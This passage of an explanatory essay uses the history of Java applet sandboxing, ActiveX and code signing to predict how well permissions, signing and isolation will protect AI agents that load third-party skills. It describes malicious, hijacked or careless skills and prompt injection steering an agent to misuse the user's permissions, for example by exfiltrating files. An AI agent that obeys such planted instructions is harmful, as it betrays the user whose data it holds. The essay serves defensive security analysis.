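# What the failures of mobile-code sandboxing predict for AI agents that load untrusted skills

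## Mobile code, agent skills and the problem they share

Mobile code is software that a computer fetches from elsewhere and runs, often without anyone having deliberately installed it. It became common in the mid-1990s, when web browsers began to download small programs along with web pages, and browser makers had to find a way to run a stranger's program without giving the stranger control of the machine. AI agents now raise a similar problem. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read files, run commands and send messages as well as produce text. Since late 2025, people have extended agents with *skills*, folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that anyone can write and publish. Someone who installs a skill from a public registry (a marketplace or repository of skills) lets a stranger steer a program that acts with the installer's permissions. Browser makers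 spent decades on the older problem, abandoning some defences and making others standard. Their record is the best available guide to which defences will work for skills.

Java applets and ActiveX controls took opposite approaches to running code from the web. An applet was a small program embedded in a web page, which a browser plugin ran inside a *sandbox*, a mechanism that limits what code can do regardless of what it attempts. ActiveX controls, which Microsoft introduced with Internet Explorer 3.0 in 1996, were reusable Windows components that a web page could call on. *Vulnerability Detection in ActiveX Controls through Automated Fuzz Testing* (Dormann and Plakosh, 2008) points out that no sandbox limited them. Microsoft relied instead on *code signing*, a cryptographic mark that shows who published a file and that the file has not changed since. Once a user had accepted a control, it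 had "free range over the entire machine", according to *Guidelines on Active Content and Mobile Code* (Jansen, Winograd and Scarfone, 2008), written for US federal agencies. In *How Does Java Security Stack Up?*, a section of *Securing Java* (1999), Gary McGraw and Edward Felten wrote that ActiveX had a model of trust but no enforcement, because a control either ran with full privileges or did not run. They preferred Java's approach because it let people run code they had no reason to trust, though browsers eventually dropped applets too.

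### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched the format on 16 October 2025 in the post *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, and published it as an open standard that December. Other companies' agents now read the same folders. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts several dozen products, including GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex.

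The current Agent Skills *Specification* defines a skill as a directory with one required file, `SKILL.md`. The file opens with a short block of metadata, which must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description, at most 1,024 characters long, of what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow the metadata and are written in ordinary prose, in any format the author likes. The directory may also hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates.

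The standard includes an optional, experimental metadata field, `allowed-tools`, which lists the tools that a skill's author wants approved in advance. The field looks like a permission system, but it does not forbid other tools. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, checks the field when authorising tool use, while Anthropic's kit for building other agents ignores it.

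Suppose a company's accounts department writes a skill called `expense-report`. According to its description, the skill totals receipts and emails an expense report, and an agent should use it when someone wants to claim expenses. The instructions tell the agent to read the receipts in a folder the user names, run a script called `total.py` to add up the amounts, put the result in a template and email it to the accounts department. A separate reference file covers foreign currencies.

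An agent loads this skill in stages, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its *context window*) and a user may have dozens of skills installed.

1. At startup the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill and nothing else, at a cost of about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). Claude receives them in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the user types.
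2. The user asks for help claiming the costs of a trip. The model compares the request with the descriptions, finds that `expense-report` fits, and opens `SKILL.md`, whose whole text now enters the context window. The specification recommends keeping that text under 5,000 tokens.
3. The model follows the instructions and opens further files only as it needs them. If every receipt is in the local currency, the currency file stays unread.
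4. When the instructions call for `total.py`, the agent runs it from the command line and receives the output, in this case a sum of money.

Two features of this sequence matter for security. First, the model usually makes the choice in the second step. The Agent Skills project's guide for developers reports that most implementations rely on the model's judgement instead of keyword matching, so whoever writes a skill's description influences when the skill is used. Second, an agent could read a script before running it, but the ordinary sequence does not include that step. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation presents this as a saving, because the script's code never enters the context window and so uses no tokens. Li and colleagues, however, conclude that the agent acts on a result without having seen what produced it.

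A script's access depends on the product. On the Claude API, which developers use to build on Claude, skills run in a container with no network access. In the claude.ai app, network access depends on the user's and the administrator's settings. In Claude Code, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. The same `expense-report` folder is therefore well confined in one product and hardly confined in another, so a claim about whether skills are sandboxed means little unless the product is specified.

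Anthropic advises people to use skills only from trusted sources, which it defines as skills they wrote themselves or got from Anthropic. It also tells them to audit every bundled file, look for network calls or file access that the skill's stated purpose does not explain, and treat a skill like any other software they install. The post that launched the format was a little looser and allowed skills from "less-trusted" sources after a thorough audit. Under either version, users are in roughly the same position as ActiveX users in 1996. They decide in advance whether to trust a publisher, then rely on whatever enforcement the product provides. Public registries exist to distribute skills that fall outside Anthropic's definition of trusted, and researchers have since found malicious skills in them.

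### Whose permissions a skill uses

Much of the danger comes from the way ordinary operating systems grant permissions. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines *ambient authority* as authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and compares it to a building whose doors have no keys and open for anyone deemed worthy. Unix file permissions work this way. A program's request to open a file succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under, with no credential for the task at hand. When `total.py` runs unconfined on an employee's laptop, it can therefore open the employee's tax return as easily as a taxi receipt.

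The opposite ideal is *least privilege*. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) argued that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They reasoned that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. For `expense-report`, the smallest set is easy to list: read one folder and the skill's own files, run one script, write one document, and send one message to one address.

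Li and colleagues use set notation to describe the gap between the ideal and the practice. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be all the actions open to the agent, meaning its file operations, its network calls and the programs it can start, and let $\mathcal{D}_i \subseteq \mathcal{A}$ be the actions that skill $i$ declares in its description and optional fields. Nothing in the format confines the skill to $\mathcal{D}_i$, so every installed skill can also use the actions in $\mathcal{A} \setminus \mathcal{D}_i$. For the expense skill, $\mathcal{D}_i$ contains only a few actions, while $\mathcal{A}$ may include nearly everything the employee could do at the keyboard. The format also does not require $\mathcal{D}_i$ to be complete, so a company that wanted to confine the skill would have to work out what the skill needs.

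A third idea explains how a program can do harm with permissions it legitimately holds. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler recorded usage statistics in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's optional debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

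Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler's output routine had been correct until the staff added the new permission. He thought the problem was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use for each file. His remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that names a file and carries the right to use it. To get debugging output, the user would have had to supply a capability for the destination file, and this user had none for the billing file.

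An agent is a deputy in this sense. It holds the user's permissions and takes direction from the user, from skill authors and sometimes from the documents it reads. The last case is called *prompt injection*, in which a language model treats text from an untrusted source as instructions. A receipt and `SKILL.md` both reach the model as text in the same context window, and no operating-system permission distinguishes between them there.

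### Three kinds of author and seven kinds of defence

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three groups of people who may cause harm. Malicious authors publish a skill to steal data or manipulate the agent. Supply-chain attackers take over a skill that was safe, for instance by seizing its publisher's account or code repository. Negligent developers write unsafe skills without meaning harm. A careless version of `expense-report`, for example, might tell the agent to search the employee's whole home directory for receipts instead of asking for a folder, and the agent would also read any medical letters and contracts stored there.

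A hijacked skill has an advantage over a new malicious one because people already use it. Li and colleagues observe that a user approves a skill's identity rather than a particular version of its contents, so the approval still applies after the instructions change. For skills on Anthropic's API, the company's *Skills for enterprise* recommends specifying a fixed version in production, since a request that names no version gets whatever a colleague uploaded last.

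A defence can work well against one of these groups and do nothing about another. A signature exposes tampering by an outsider who lacks the publisher's key, but it doesn't protect against a malicious author who signs the skill or an honest author who makes a mistake. A sandbox works the same way whatever the author's motive, and McGraw and Felten argued in *Securing Java* that even an imperfect one would probably stop a buggy program from destroying important data.

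Jansen and colleagues illustrated four technical safeguards for mobile code: filtering it on arrival, caging it, verifying its signature and verifying a proof of its properties. The seven defences below include these four, along with measures that depend on people and measures that reduce what a program may do in the first place.

| Defence | How it works | Applied to `expense-report` |
|---|---|---|
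| Restrict at run time | The software running the code refuses forbidden operations as they occur | `total.py` cannot open files outside the receipts folder |
| Authenticate the publisher | A signature identifies the publisher and reveals later changes | The employee can confirm that the accounts department issued this copy |
| Check beforehand | A tool examines the package before anything runs; *static verification* establishes a property of a program this way | A checker confirms that `total.py` makes no network calls |
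| Review | A registry vets what publishers submit | A reviewer compares the files with the description before listing the skill |
| Ask | The software leaves a decision to the user, or to the model | The employee sees the message and its address before it goes out |
| Isolate | The code runs in a separate process, container or virtual machine | The script runs in a container that holds only the receipts |
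| Limit authority | Designers control which outside addresses a process can reach (*egress control*) and where labelled data may go (*information-flow control*) | The agent can send the report to the accounts department and nowhere else |

### Where the comparison with applets may fail

Scripts in agent skills closely resemble earlier mobile code. `total.py` is a program from elsewhere that runs on the user's machine, so the lessons of applets and ActiveX controls probably still apply when a language model starts it.

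Skills arrive in a slightly safer way than applets did. A browser ran an applet because someone had visited a page, whereas most people install a skill on purpose. However, agents also commonly pick up skills stored inside the project they are working on, so a programmer who downloads a stranger's project may get its skills too, much as visitors to a web page in the 1990s got its applets. The Agent Skills guide suggests loading these skills only after the user has marked the project folder as trusted.

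Confinement hampers a skill more than it hampered an applet. An applet could draw an animation or a weather map without access to the user's files, yet according to *Securing Java*, developers were impatient to get out of the original sandbox. The expense skill is useless without access to private documents and a way to send information out. Any workable restriction has to allow some of both, which requires finer-grained rules than the applet sandbox had at first.

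The comparison is weakest for a skill's prose. To open a file, an applet had to call a function, and that call went through the Java runtime. A sentence in `SKILL.md` performs no operation. The model reads it and then uses its own tools, so the request that reaches the operating system comes from the agent, which the user has already authorised. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of a boundary between instructions and data. Database software can prevent one common kind of injection by sending the query and the values that fill it through separate channels, but a skill has only one channel. By 2008 Jansen and colleagues were already warning that macros and scripts had blurred the line between code and data, and that opening a document could have the same effect as running a program. But a macro language has a fixed grammar, so a checker can at least list the commands in a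 macro, which it can't do for English prose.

The weight a model gives to that prose seems to depend on the model and the product. Li and colleagues say the specification places an active skill at "operator level", which the user's later instructions do not override, but the specification contains no such wording. Under the Agent Skills guide, only the catalogue of names and descriptions needs to go into the system prompt or a tool's description, and the model can receive the body of `SKILL.md` by reading a file. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that models differ in how they resolve conflicts between a skill and its user.

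The same words can also lead to different actions. Anthropic tells companies to test each skill on every model they use, because its effectiveness varies between models. It also tells them to test each skill alongside their others, because a new skill with too broad a description can be chosen for requests that the existing skills would otherwise have handled. Seeing `expense-report` behave well with one model and no other skills in the catalogue is therefore evidence about that combination. It is weaker evidence than a test of `total.py`, because the script will compute the same total from the same figures whichever model calls it.

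The last difference could work in the user's favour. The Java runtime enforced rules about operations regardless of their purpose. A model may refuse an instruction to copy the user's address book because it has nothing to do with expenses, a protection applet users did not have. It is hard to know how reliable this protection is, since Li and colleagues cite reports of models behaving differently under identical attacks. It also covers only what the model reads, and in the ordinary loading sequence `total.py` runs without the model reading any of it.

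## The Java applet sandbox: permission checks inside the runtime

Java's designers built the applet sandbox into the Java runtime, the program that executes Java code. An applet shared a process with the libraries it called and, in early browsers, with the browser as well. The operating system could not distinguish the applet's requests from others made by the same process, so the runtime had to determine whether a request for a file or network connection came from a stranger's code. Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*, noted two practical advantages. Java was easy to embed in other software, and calls between an applet and a library were fast because they did not cross from one protected region of memory to another. However, the user's safety depended on the runtime being correct.

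### How the runtime decided on a request

The Java applet sandbox relied mainly on three mechanisms. Class loaders brought code into the runtime and recorded where it came from. A bytecode verifier examined the compiled code before it ran. The Security Manager decided whether running code could use a particular resource. In *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016), Holzinger, Triller and colleagues count more than a dozen mechanisms in the full sandbox and describe it as one of the most complex security models in the world.

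A Java program consists of units of code called classes. One class loader, the bootstrap loader, loaded Java's standard library, and other loaders loaded the rest. The runtime then assigned each class to a *protection domain*, which carried a set of permissions. Classes in the standard library received every permission. An applet's classes received very few, so an applet could normally connect to the server it came from but could not read the user's files.

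Before a library function touched a sensitive resource, it called the Security Manager. The Security Manager looked at the *call stack*, the runtime's list of functions that have started but not finished, with each function listed above the one that called it. It allowed the operation only if the class of every function on the list had the necessary permission. This check is called *stack inspection*.

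Suppose a weather applet tries to open the user's tax return. It calls the library class that opens files, and that class calls the Security Manager. The call stack holds the library class, which may read any file, and the applet, which may not. The runtime blocks the request because both need permission.

This rule would also block harmless requests. In *JEP 486*, a formal proposal to change the Java platform, Mullan and Buckley give the example of a program that asks for the local time. Java's time library has to read a time-zone file inside the Java installation. If the weather applet asks for the time, the applet is on the stack when the library opens that file, so plain stack inspection blocks the request.

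Java's solution was a function called `doPrivileged`. A programmer who calls it in a library class is vouching that untrusted code can safely use the operation in this particular way. Stack inspection then stops at that class and ignores its callers.

| Call stack, most recent first | May it read the time-zone file? | Without `doPrivileged` | With `doPrivileged` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library class that opens files | Yes | Passes | Passes |
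| Library class that tells the time | Yes | Passes | Passes, and inspection stops here |
| Weather applet | No | Fails, so the runtime refuses | The runtime does not check it |

The rule is short in mathematical form. Number the entries on the stack from 1 (the most recent) to $n$, and let $P_i$ be the permissions of entry $i$. A request that needs permission $p$ succeeds when

$$p \in P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_k .$$

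Normally $k = n$, so the least trusted code on the stack sets the limit. If any entries have called `doPrivileged`, $k$ is the position of the most recent one. In the time-zone example, $n = 3$ and `doPrivileged` reduces $k$ from 3 to 2.

Stack inspection was a good defence against the confused deputy problem. In Hardy's story, it would have checked the permissions of the user who named the billing file as well as the compiler's. But `doPrivileged` brought back some of the risk, because each library author who used it had to judge whether it was safe. The time library is safe because the applet can't influence which file it opens. A library class that called `doPrivileged` and then opened any file its caller named would have the same flaw as the compiler.

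### From two kinds of code to permissions for each source

The first version of the sandbox, in Java 1.0, was much simpler. According to OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from the open-source project that develops Java, it let local code use any resource and blocked remote code from all protected ones. Java 1.0 had only eight packages of standard library classes, so its developers could realistically add a check to every sensitive function.

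Two developments made this division inadequate. Developers wanted applets that could do more, so Java added signed applets, which could receive the same access as local programs. Meanwhile, the library grew quickly. Java 1.1 added database connections, calls to programs on other machines, and *reflection*, which lets a program inspect and alter its own classes. All trusted code could use these features, whether it needed them or not.

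Java 1.2 replaced the two groups with least privilege. The runtime would treat all code as untrusted by default, and the user or administrator would grant specific permissions to code from a given location, called a codebase. For instance, a policy could let code from a company's server read one directory and connect to one database. In principle, a program installed on the user's disk could have fewer permissions than an applet from the internet.

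This also widened the Security Manager's purpose. It was first meant to protect against malicious code from elsewhere, but its designers now hoped it would also limit the damage when an attacker exploited a mistake in non-malicious code. People hope permissions for skills will do both, since malicious authors and negligent developers both write skills.

### What researchers found when they attacked it

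Within a year of Java's release, Dean, Felten and Wallach found serious flaws in the sandbox in two browsers, HotJava, from Java's creator Sun Microsystems, and Netscape Navigator 2.0. Neither browser reliably enforced the rule that an applet could connect only to its home server. In HotJava, an applet could learn the user's login name and route the browser's web traffic through an attacker's machine. The most serious flaw let an applet defeat Java's type system, the rules that stop code from treating one kind of object as another. The applet could then change almost any variable in the runtime, including the Security Manager's.

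Sun and Netscape patched many of the individual flaws, but the criticisms of the design were harder to address. Dean and colleagues compared the Security Manager with the textbook *reference monitor*, a component that controls all access to protected resources. A reference monitor has to run on every access, resist tampering, and be verifiable. They concluded that the Security Manager had weaknesses in all three respects. It ran only when library code called it, so if a library author forgot the call, the operation went ahead. An attacker could tamper with it through the type-system flaw. Nobody could verify it, because Java had no precise definition of what a program meant.

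They also could not find a small, well-defined set of components on which security depended, even though the Java library was still small in 1996. The verifier, the runtime and, in HotJava's case, a substantial browser all had to be correct.

Holzinger and colleagues collected 87 publicly available exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for Java vulnerabilities with identifiers from 2003 to 2013. They tested each one in isolation, discarded those they could not get to work, cut the others down to their essential code and merged the duplicates. Of the 61 distinct exploits that remained, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely, 3 revealed information and 2 disrupted the machine.

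That sample includes only successful attacks, so it can't show how often the sandbox held. It is also lopsided, since 52 of the original 87 exploits came from one Polish research company, Security Explorations. It does show that when the sandbox broke, most attacks gained every permission rather than a single extra one, such as access to one file. They often did this by switching off the Security Manager, an object inside the same runtime as the hostile code.

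Confused deputies featured in 22 of the 61 exploits (36%). Stack inspection was supposed to prevent them, but some library functions looked only at their immediate caller instead of the whole stack, and skipped the permission check if that caller was a trusted library class. Hostile code could not pass the check itself, but it could sometimes get a trusted class to make the call on its behalf. Holzinger and colleagues call these functions *caller-sensitive* and estimate that changing or replacing them would have made all 22 exploits unworkable.

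Holzinger and colleagues distinguish two ways code gained privileges. A class that calls `doPrivileged` elevates its privileges *explicitly*, and a reviewer can search for the call. A caller-sensitive function elevates privileges *implicitly*, because the trusted class gets special treatment that its author may not know about. Four exploits abused explicit elevation, all on IBM's version of Java, while more than 20 abused implicit elevation. Holzinger and colleagues think this suggests that explicit elevation is easier to control, but they want more thorough studies before drawing a firm conclusion. Explicit elevation does not seem to have been rare enough to explain the difference, since Mullan and Buckley later counted more than 1,200 functions that had to elevate their privileges.

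Java's restricted classes complicate Hardy's case for capabilities. Java protected these powerful internal classes by keeping references to them from untrusted code. Any code that did obtain a reference could use the class without further checks, which is roughly how a capability works. Of the 61 exploits, 32 used at least one restricted class. Holzinger and colleagues concluded that the approach was very hard to implement securely and recommended permission checks instead. But a capability system is secure only if code cannot get references it was not given, and Java's reflection features offered many ways to get them. The result is therefore stronger evidence against adding capabilities to a system that leaks references than against capabilities themselves.

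Fixes often did not last. In the conference talk *Java in(security)*, Gowdiak (2016), the founder of Security Explorations, described a 2013 patch from Oracle, which had taken over Java when it bought Sun in 2010. Changing four characters in the original demonstration code was enough to defeat the patch. Holzinger and colleagues likewise found that vendors tended to patch the specific hole without fixing the underlying problem, so attackers could replace one part of an exploit and keep using the rest.

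Gowdiak also identified a problem with fine-grained permissions that better programming would not have solved. Code with any one of several Java permissions, including the permission to create a class loader, could obtain all the others. An administrator who granted one of these was therefore granting every permission, probably without realising it. Gowdiak found that both Oracle's and Google's cloud services let customers' code create class loaders.

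Honest developers struggled with the model too. In *Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox*, Coker, Maass and colleagues (2015) studied how harmless open-source programs used the Security Manager. They found that developers regularly misunderstood or misused it, and that the programs did not need all of its flexibility. Exploits used it in visibly different ways, so the researchers derived two restrictions from those differences, one on changing the Security Manager and one on raising privileges. These stopped a representative share of recent exploits without breaking the harmless programs. Much of the flexibility that made the sandbox hard to secure was therefore of little use to honest developers.

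### Oracle's retreat from unsigned applets, 2012 to 2014

Attacks on Java in the browser peaked around 2013. Gowdiak cites a Cisco report in which Java accounted for 91% of that year's *indicators of compromise* (traces that an attacker has broken into a system). In January 2013 a US government alert, CISA's *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability*, warned that a flaw let an applet grant itself permission to run any code, and that attackers were reportedly already using it. A user could fall victim by visiting a compromised but legitimate website. Oracle had released a fix, but the alert still advised people to consider disabling Java in their browsers because more flaws would probably be found.

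Oracle responded by restricting which applets could run. Its release notes for *JDK 7u10*, *JDK 7u11*, *JDK 7u21* and *JDK 7u51* record most of the steps, and its notice to applet developers, *Developers*, records the rest.

| Java 7 update | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | December 2012 | Users can turn off Java in the browser, or choose one of four security levels for unsigned applets |
| 11 | January 2013 | The default level rises from Medium to High, and Java always warns before running an unsigned applet |
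| 21 | April 2013 | Java asks for permission before running any applet |
| 40 | September 2013 | Users can no longer turn off the warning for unsigned applets |
| 51 | January 2014 | The High level blocks applets without a signature from a recognised authority, unless the user has listed the site as an exception |

These changes effectively gave up the sandbox's original purpose of letting people run an applet without trusting its author. From January 2014, the default settings required an applet to have a recognised publisher's signature even to run inside the sandbox. Oracle kept the sandbox as a second line of defence, used only after a decision to trust the applet.

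### Why Java's developers removed the Security Manager

The Security Manager lasted longer than the applets it was built for, because programs on servers and desktops could use it too. Java 17 marked it for removal in 2021, and *JEP 411* gives three reasons why few developers had adopted it.

The permissions were brittle. A policy could not express the rule "allow everything except reading files". Once the Security Manager was on, it refused every sensitive operation that the policy did not allow, so a developer who wanted to restrict only file reading had to discover and list every other sensitive operation the program performed.

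Libraries were also hard to write. Stack inspection checked every caller, so a program needed the permissions of any library it used as well as its own, unless the library's author had used `doPrivileged` carefully. This spread of permissions from libraries to their callers was the opposite of least privilege. The easiest solution was to grant every permission to the whole file of code. The checks were slow too, so Java left the Security Manager off by default for programs started from the command line.

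According to Mullan and Buckley, more than 1,000 methods in the Java library had to check for permission, and more than 1,200 had to elevate their privileges. Java's developers had to review every change to these methods with the Security Manager in mind, although its use was "exceedingly rare". In Mullan and Buckley's experience, most of the few applications that enabled it granted all permissions to their code and so got no benefit from it.

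Mullan and Buckley belong to the team that had to maintain the Security Manager, so they had an interest in showing that nobody needed it, and they give no survey data on its use. But events after 2021 support their view. Java 17 and later releases printed a warning whenever someone enabled the Security Manager, and they saw hardly any discussion of these warnings. Few tools supported the Security Manager, and the maintainers of several of them, including the web server Tomcat, dropped that support.

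Java's developers disabled the Security Manager permanently in JDK 24, released in 2025. A program that tries to turn it on now stops with an error. JDK 26, released in March 2026, removed the Applet API, the library classes that applets were built on (OpenJDK, *JEP 504*, 2024; InfoQ, 2026). For programs that still need confinement, Mullan and Buckley recommend containers, virtual machines and operating system restrictions.

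Ron Pressler, a member of Oracle's Java team, explained the reasoning behind that recommendation in a 2021 Inside Java post, *Security and Sandboxing Post SecurityManager*. The post classifies sandboxes by where they check and what they take into account. A *shallow* sandbox limits which functions the code may call. A *deep* sandbox lets the code call any function but blocks forbidden operations near where the program interacts with the operating system or hardware. For a program that uses a large library, a deep sandbox is usually easier to get right because its designers need to consider a limited number of operations, such as writing a file, instead of possibly hundreds of thousands of functions that might lead to them.

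A deep sandbox can be *simple*, applying the same rule to an operation whichever code requests it, or *path-dependent*, deciding by the chain of code that led to the request. A simple one would let both the time library and the weather applet read the time-zone file, or neither. The Security Manager was path-dependent, so it could let the library read the file for its own use and still refuse the applet.

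Pressler thought this flexibility was the reason the Security Manager failed in practice. A complex program needs a long list of permissions, and it's hard to judge whether such a list is safe. Amazon uses mathematical methods to analyse policies even for its simpler sandboxes. The list also depends on how the program and its libraries work internally, so someone has to work it out again whenever the program or a library is updated. Modern programs also pass work between threads (sequences of execution within one program). The new thread's call stack doesn't show which code requested the work, so a developer has to pass that information along manually.

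Pressler also thought shallow sandboxes were useful, mainly for plugins that an application's owner trusts but wants to keep from interfering with the application. He did not recommend them for hostile code, and he called mixing trusted and untrusted code in one process "a hard problem".

### Whether the sandbox's failures ended the applet

Applets may have disappeared for reasons largely unrelated to security. *The Feature That Made Java Famous Was Already Dead*, a post on a personal blog, attributes their decline to slow early Java runtimes, dial-up connections and clashes between Java versions. Open web standards then replaced applets. From about 2005, techniques called AJAX let a web page fetch new data without reloading, so developers could build interactive pages without a plugin. Between 2015 and 2017, Chrome and Firefox removed the interface that the Java plugin relied on, so applets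 could no longer run in either browser.

Java's own developers give a similar account. Inside Java's *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* (2025) attributes the removal of the Applet API to changes in how people distribute software and to the end of browser plugins. It calls the disabling of the Security Manager "the final nail", but by then applets had been impossible to run in modern browsers for years. In *JEP 411*, OpenJDK reverses the cause and effect, saying that the Security Manager had lost much of its purpose because Java no longer supported applets. Oracle had already removed its plugin from JDK 11 in 2018.

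The rival explanation is therefore largely right about applets, so their disappearance is poor evidence about the sandbox. The exploits of 2012 and 2013 may well have made browser makers more eager to drop plugins, but we can't tell how much from the order of events.

Servers offer a better test, because slow downloads and browser plugins did not matter there. Few server applications used the Security Manager, but this may partly reflect low demand, since servers mostly run code their owners trust. Pressler points out that the main danger to servers is an attacker who sends harmful data to trusted code, and *JEP 411* notes that the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness on a 2020 industry list. Low demand is a harder explanation to apply to the blanket grants, because the people who made them had chosen to turn the Security Manager on.

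Some cloud companies did have a strong reason to confine code on servers, because they ran programs their customers had written. Google App Engine and Oracle's Java Cloud Service both relied on Java's sandbox, and Gowdiak's company reported 41 security issues in Google's cloud and 30 in Oracle's. Slow updates explain part of this, since Google's version of Java was more than a year old and lacked about 100 security fixes. But Gowdiak also found problems in restrictions that Google had added, because Google had not checked every place where code could reach a restricted class. Dean and colleagues had warned about the same kind of omission in 1996. The sandbox's technical weaknesses thus appeared even where none of the commercial reasons for the applet's decline applied.

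### What to expect of fine-grained permissions inside an agent

Pressler's classification applies to agents with little adjustment. For example, an employee might use an agent for both expenses and tax questions, with the `expense-report` skill installed and a tax return stored on the same laptop.

| Type of sandbox | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|
| Shallow | The agent has no tool for opening files while it uses `expense-report` |
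| Simple deep | Nothing the agent runs can open the tax return |
| Path-dependent deep | The agent can open the tax return when the employee asks about tax, but not when `expense-report` led to the request |

The employee wants the path-dependent rule. The shallow rule would stop the skill from reading receipts, and the simple one would stop the agent from helping with tax. The standard's optional `allowed-tools` field provides none of these rules. The pressure that led Java's designers to per-codebase permissions therefore also applies to agents, and is probably stronger, because skills need private documents to be useful.

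Applying a path-dependent rule requires knowing what led to a request. The Java runtime had an exact record of this in its call stack. When a model asks to open a file, however, the request follows from everything in its context window, including the user's question, the skill's instructions and any documents it has read, and no record shows which of these was responsible. If a cautious system treated every text in the window as if it were on the stack, it would allow only actions that every text had permission for. The agent could then do nothing after reading a receipt from a stranger, because the receipt should have no permissions. Someone would have to add exceptions, which would serve the same purpose as `doPrivileged` and need the same careful judgement.

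Java had a milder form of this problem. Stack inspection does not cover code that has already finished, even if that code influenced what happened next. Holzinger and colleagues describe *history-based access control*, a proposal by Martín Abadi and Cédric Fournet that also takes into account functions that completed before the check. A skill's instructions resemble finished code because the agent may read them at the start of a long task and still be following them many steps later.

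The record of confused deputies in Java suggests that permission checks for agents are most likely to fail where they cover only the immediate caller. Java's caller-sensitive functions checked only that caller and trusted it, and more than a third of the exploits in Holzinger and colleagues' sample depended on this. An operating system likewise sees only the agent making a request, not the skill or document behind it. A skill's instructions can therefore gain the agent's permissions without an explicit call like `doPrivileged`, and Java's developers found this kind of implicit elevation harder to control than the explicit kind.

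Permission lists for skills will probably also go out of date faster than Java's did. A Java program's list changed when someone updated the program or one of its libraries, whereas a skill's needs can change when its author edits a sentence or the user switches to another model. If the accounts department adds a line telling the agent to look up exchange rates online, the existing list will block the skill. Java's history suggests that the employee, or a busy administrator, will respond by allowing all network access.

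Agents could do better than Java, because an agent with a dozen tools has far fewer places to check than a library with more than 1,000 sensitive methods. It is closer to Java 1.0, whose eight packages made checking manageable. The advantage shrinks as people connect more tools, and a single tool that can run any command on the user's computer can eliminate it. An agent with such a tool can reach a file in countless ways, much as some Java permissions were each enough to obtain all the rest. Checking calls to that tool amounts to putting a shallow sandbox around nearly the whole operating system.

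Better tools for writing policies might also help. *JEP 411* mentions the lack of tools for working out which permissions a Java program needed. A language model could draft a list of permissions for `expense-report` in seconds from the skill's instructions and scripts, and redo it after every update. That would remove much of the work that discouraged Java developers. The list might still be unsafe, particularly if the model drafts it from text that a malicious author wrote.

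On balance, the Java case predicts that vendors can build fine-grained permissions for individual skills, but most users will leave them off or grant everything. It also predicts that limits on the whole agent will provide more of the protection in practice. These predictions would be wrong if, a few years from now, most installed skills ran with much narrower permissions than the agent's own. Java did not get that far in a quarter of a century. In 2021, only a handful of applications, such as the search engine Elasticsearch, came with policies that restricted their own permissions.

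## Code signing, from ActiveX controls to signed skills

Unlike the Java sandbox, code signing leaves the user to decide whether to trust a program's author. Microsoft relied on it for ActiveX controls, and Oracle fell back on it for applets in 2014. Some publishers of agent skills have now started signing them, and three decades of signed Windows software give a fair idea of how much this will help.

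### How a signature works

Suppose the company that wrote `expense-report` wants its employees to be able to check that a copy of `total.py` is genuine. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș, 2017) describes the procedure for Windows programs. For this script, the procedure would work as follows.

1. The company generates a matched pair of keys. It keeps the *private key* secret and gives out the *public key*.
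2. The company applies to a *certificate authority*, an organisation that checks publishers' identities. The authority issues a *certificate* containing the company's name and public key, and signs it with its own key. Another authority may have certified this one, and the chain ends in a root certificate that the employee's computer already trusts.
3. The company puts `total.py` through a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short digest. Changing a single character of the file produces a different digest.
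4. The company encrypts the digest with its private key. The result is the signature, which travels with the file and the certificate.
5. The employee's computer recovers the original digest with the public key, hashes the copy it received and compares the two. If they match, the file has not changed since someone signed it with the company's private key.

Certificates expire, typically after one to three years. In 1996 an expired certificate made the signed code invalid, so publishers had to sign it again and redistribute it. Publishers now usually avoid this with a *timestamp*, a signed statement from another authority that the signature existed at a given time. Code signed while the certificate was valid can then stay valid indefinitely.

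If a thief obtains the private key, the certificate authority can *revoke* the certificate, either by adding it to a public list or by answering computers that ask about it. The authority also chooses the date from which the revocation applies. Let $t_0$ and $t_1$ be the first and last dates of the certificate's validity, $t_s$ the timestamp on the code, and $t_r$ the revocation date. The dates pass inspection if

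$$t_0 \le t_s \le t_1 \quad\text{and}\quad t_s < t_r .$$

The authority can easily get the second condition wrong by setting $t_r$ too late. If the thief signs a malicious program in March and the authority sets $t_r$ to June, when the company notices, the program still passes. The authority can instead set $t_r = t_0$, which invalidates everything ever signed with the certificate. Kotzias, Matic and colleagues recommended this *hard revocation* in *Certified PUP* (2015), but it also disables the company's own programs until the company signs them again.

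A valid signature therefore proves that the file is intact and that someone with the publisher's private key signed it. Whether that person was the publisher depends on how well the authority checked identities and the publisher guarded the key. The signature doesn't show what the publisher intended or whether the publisher is competent.

### Full privileges in exchange for a name

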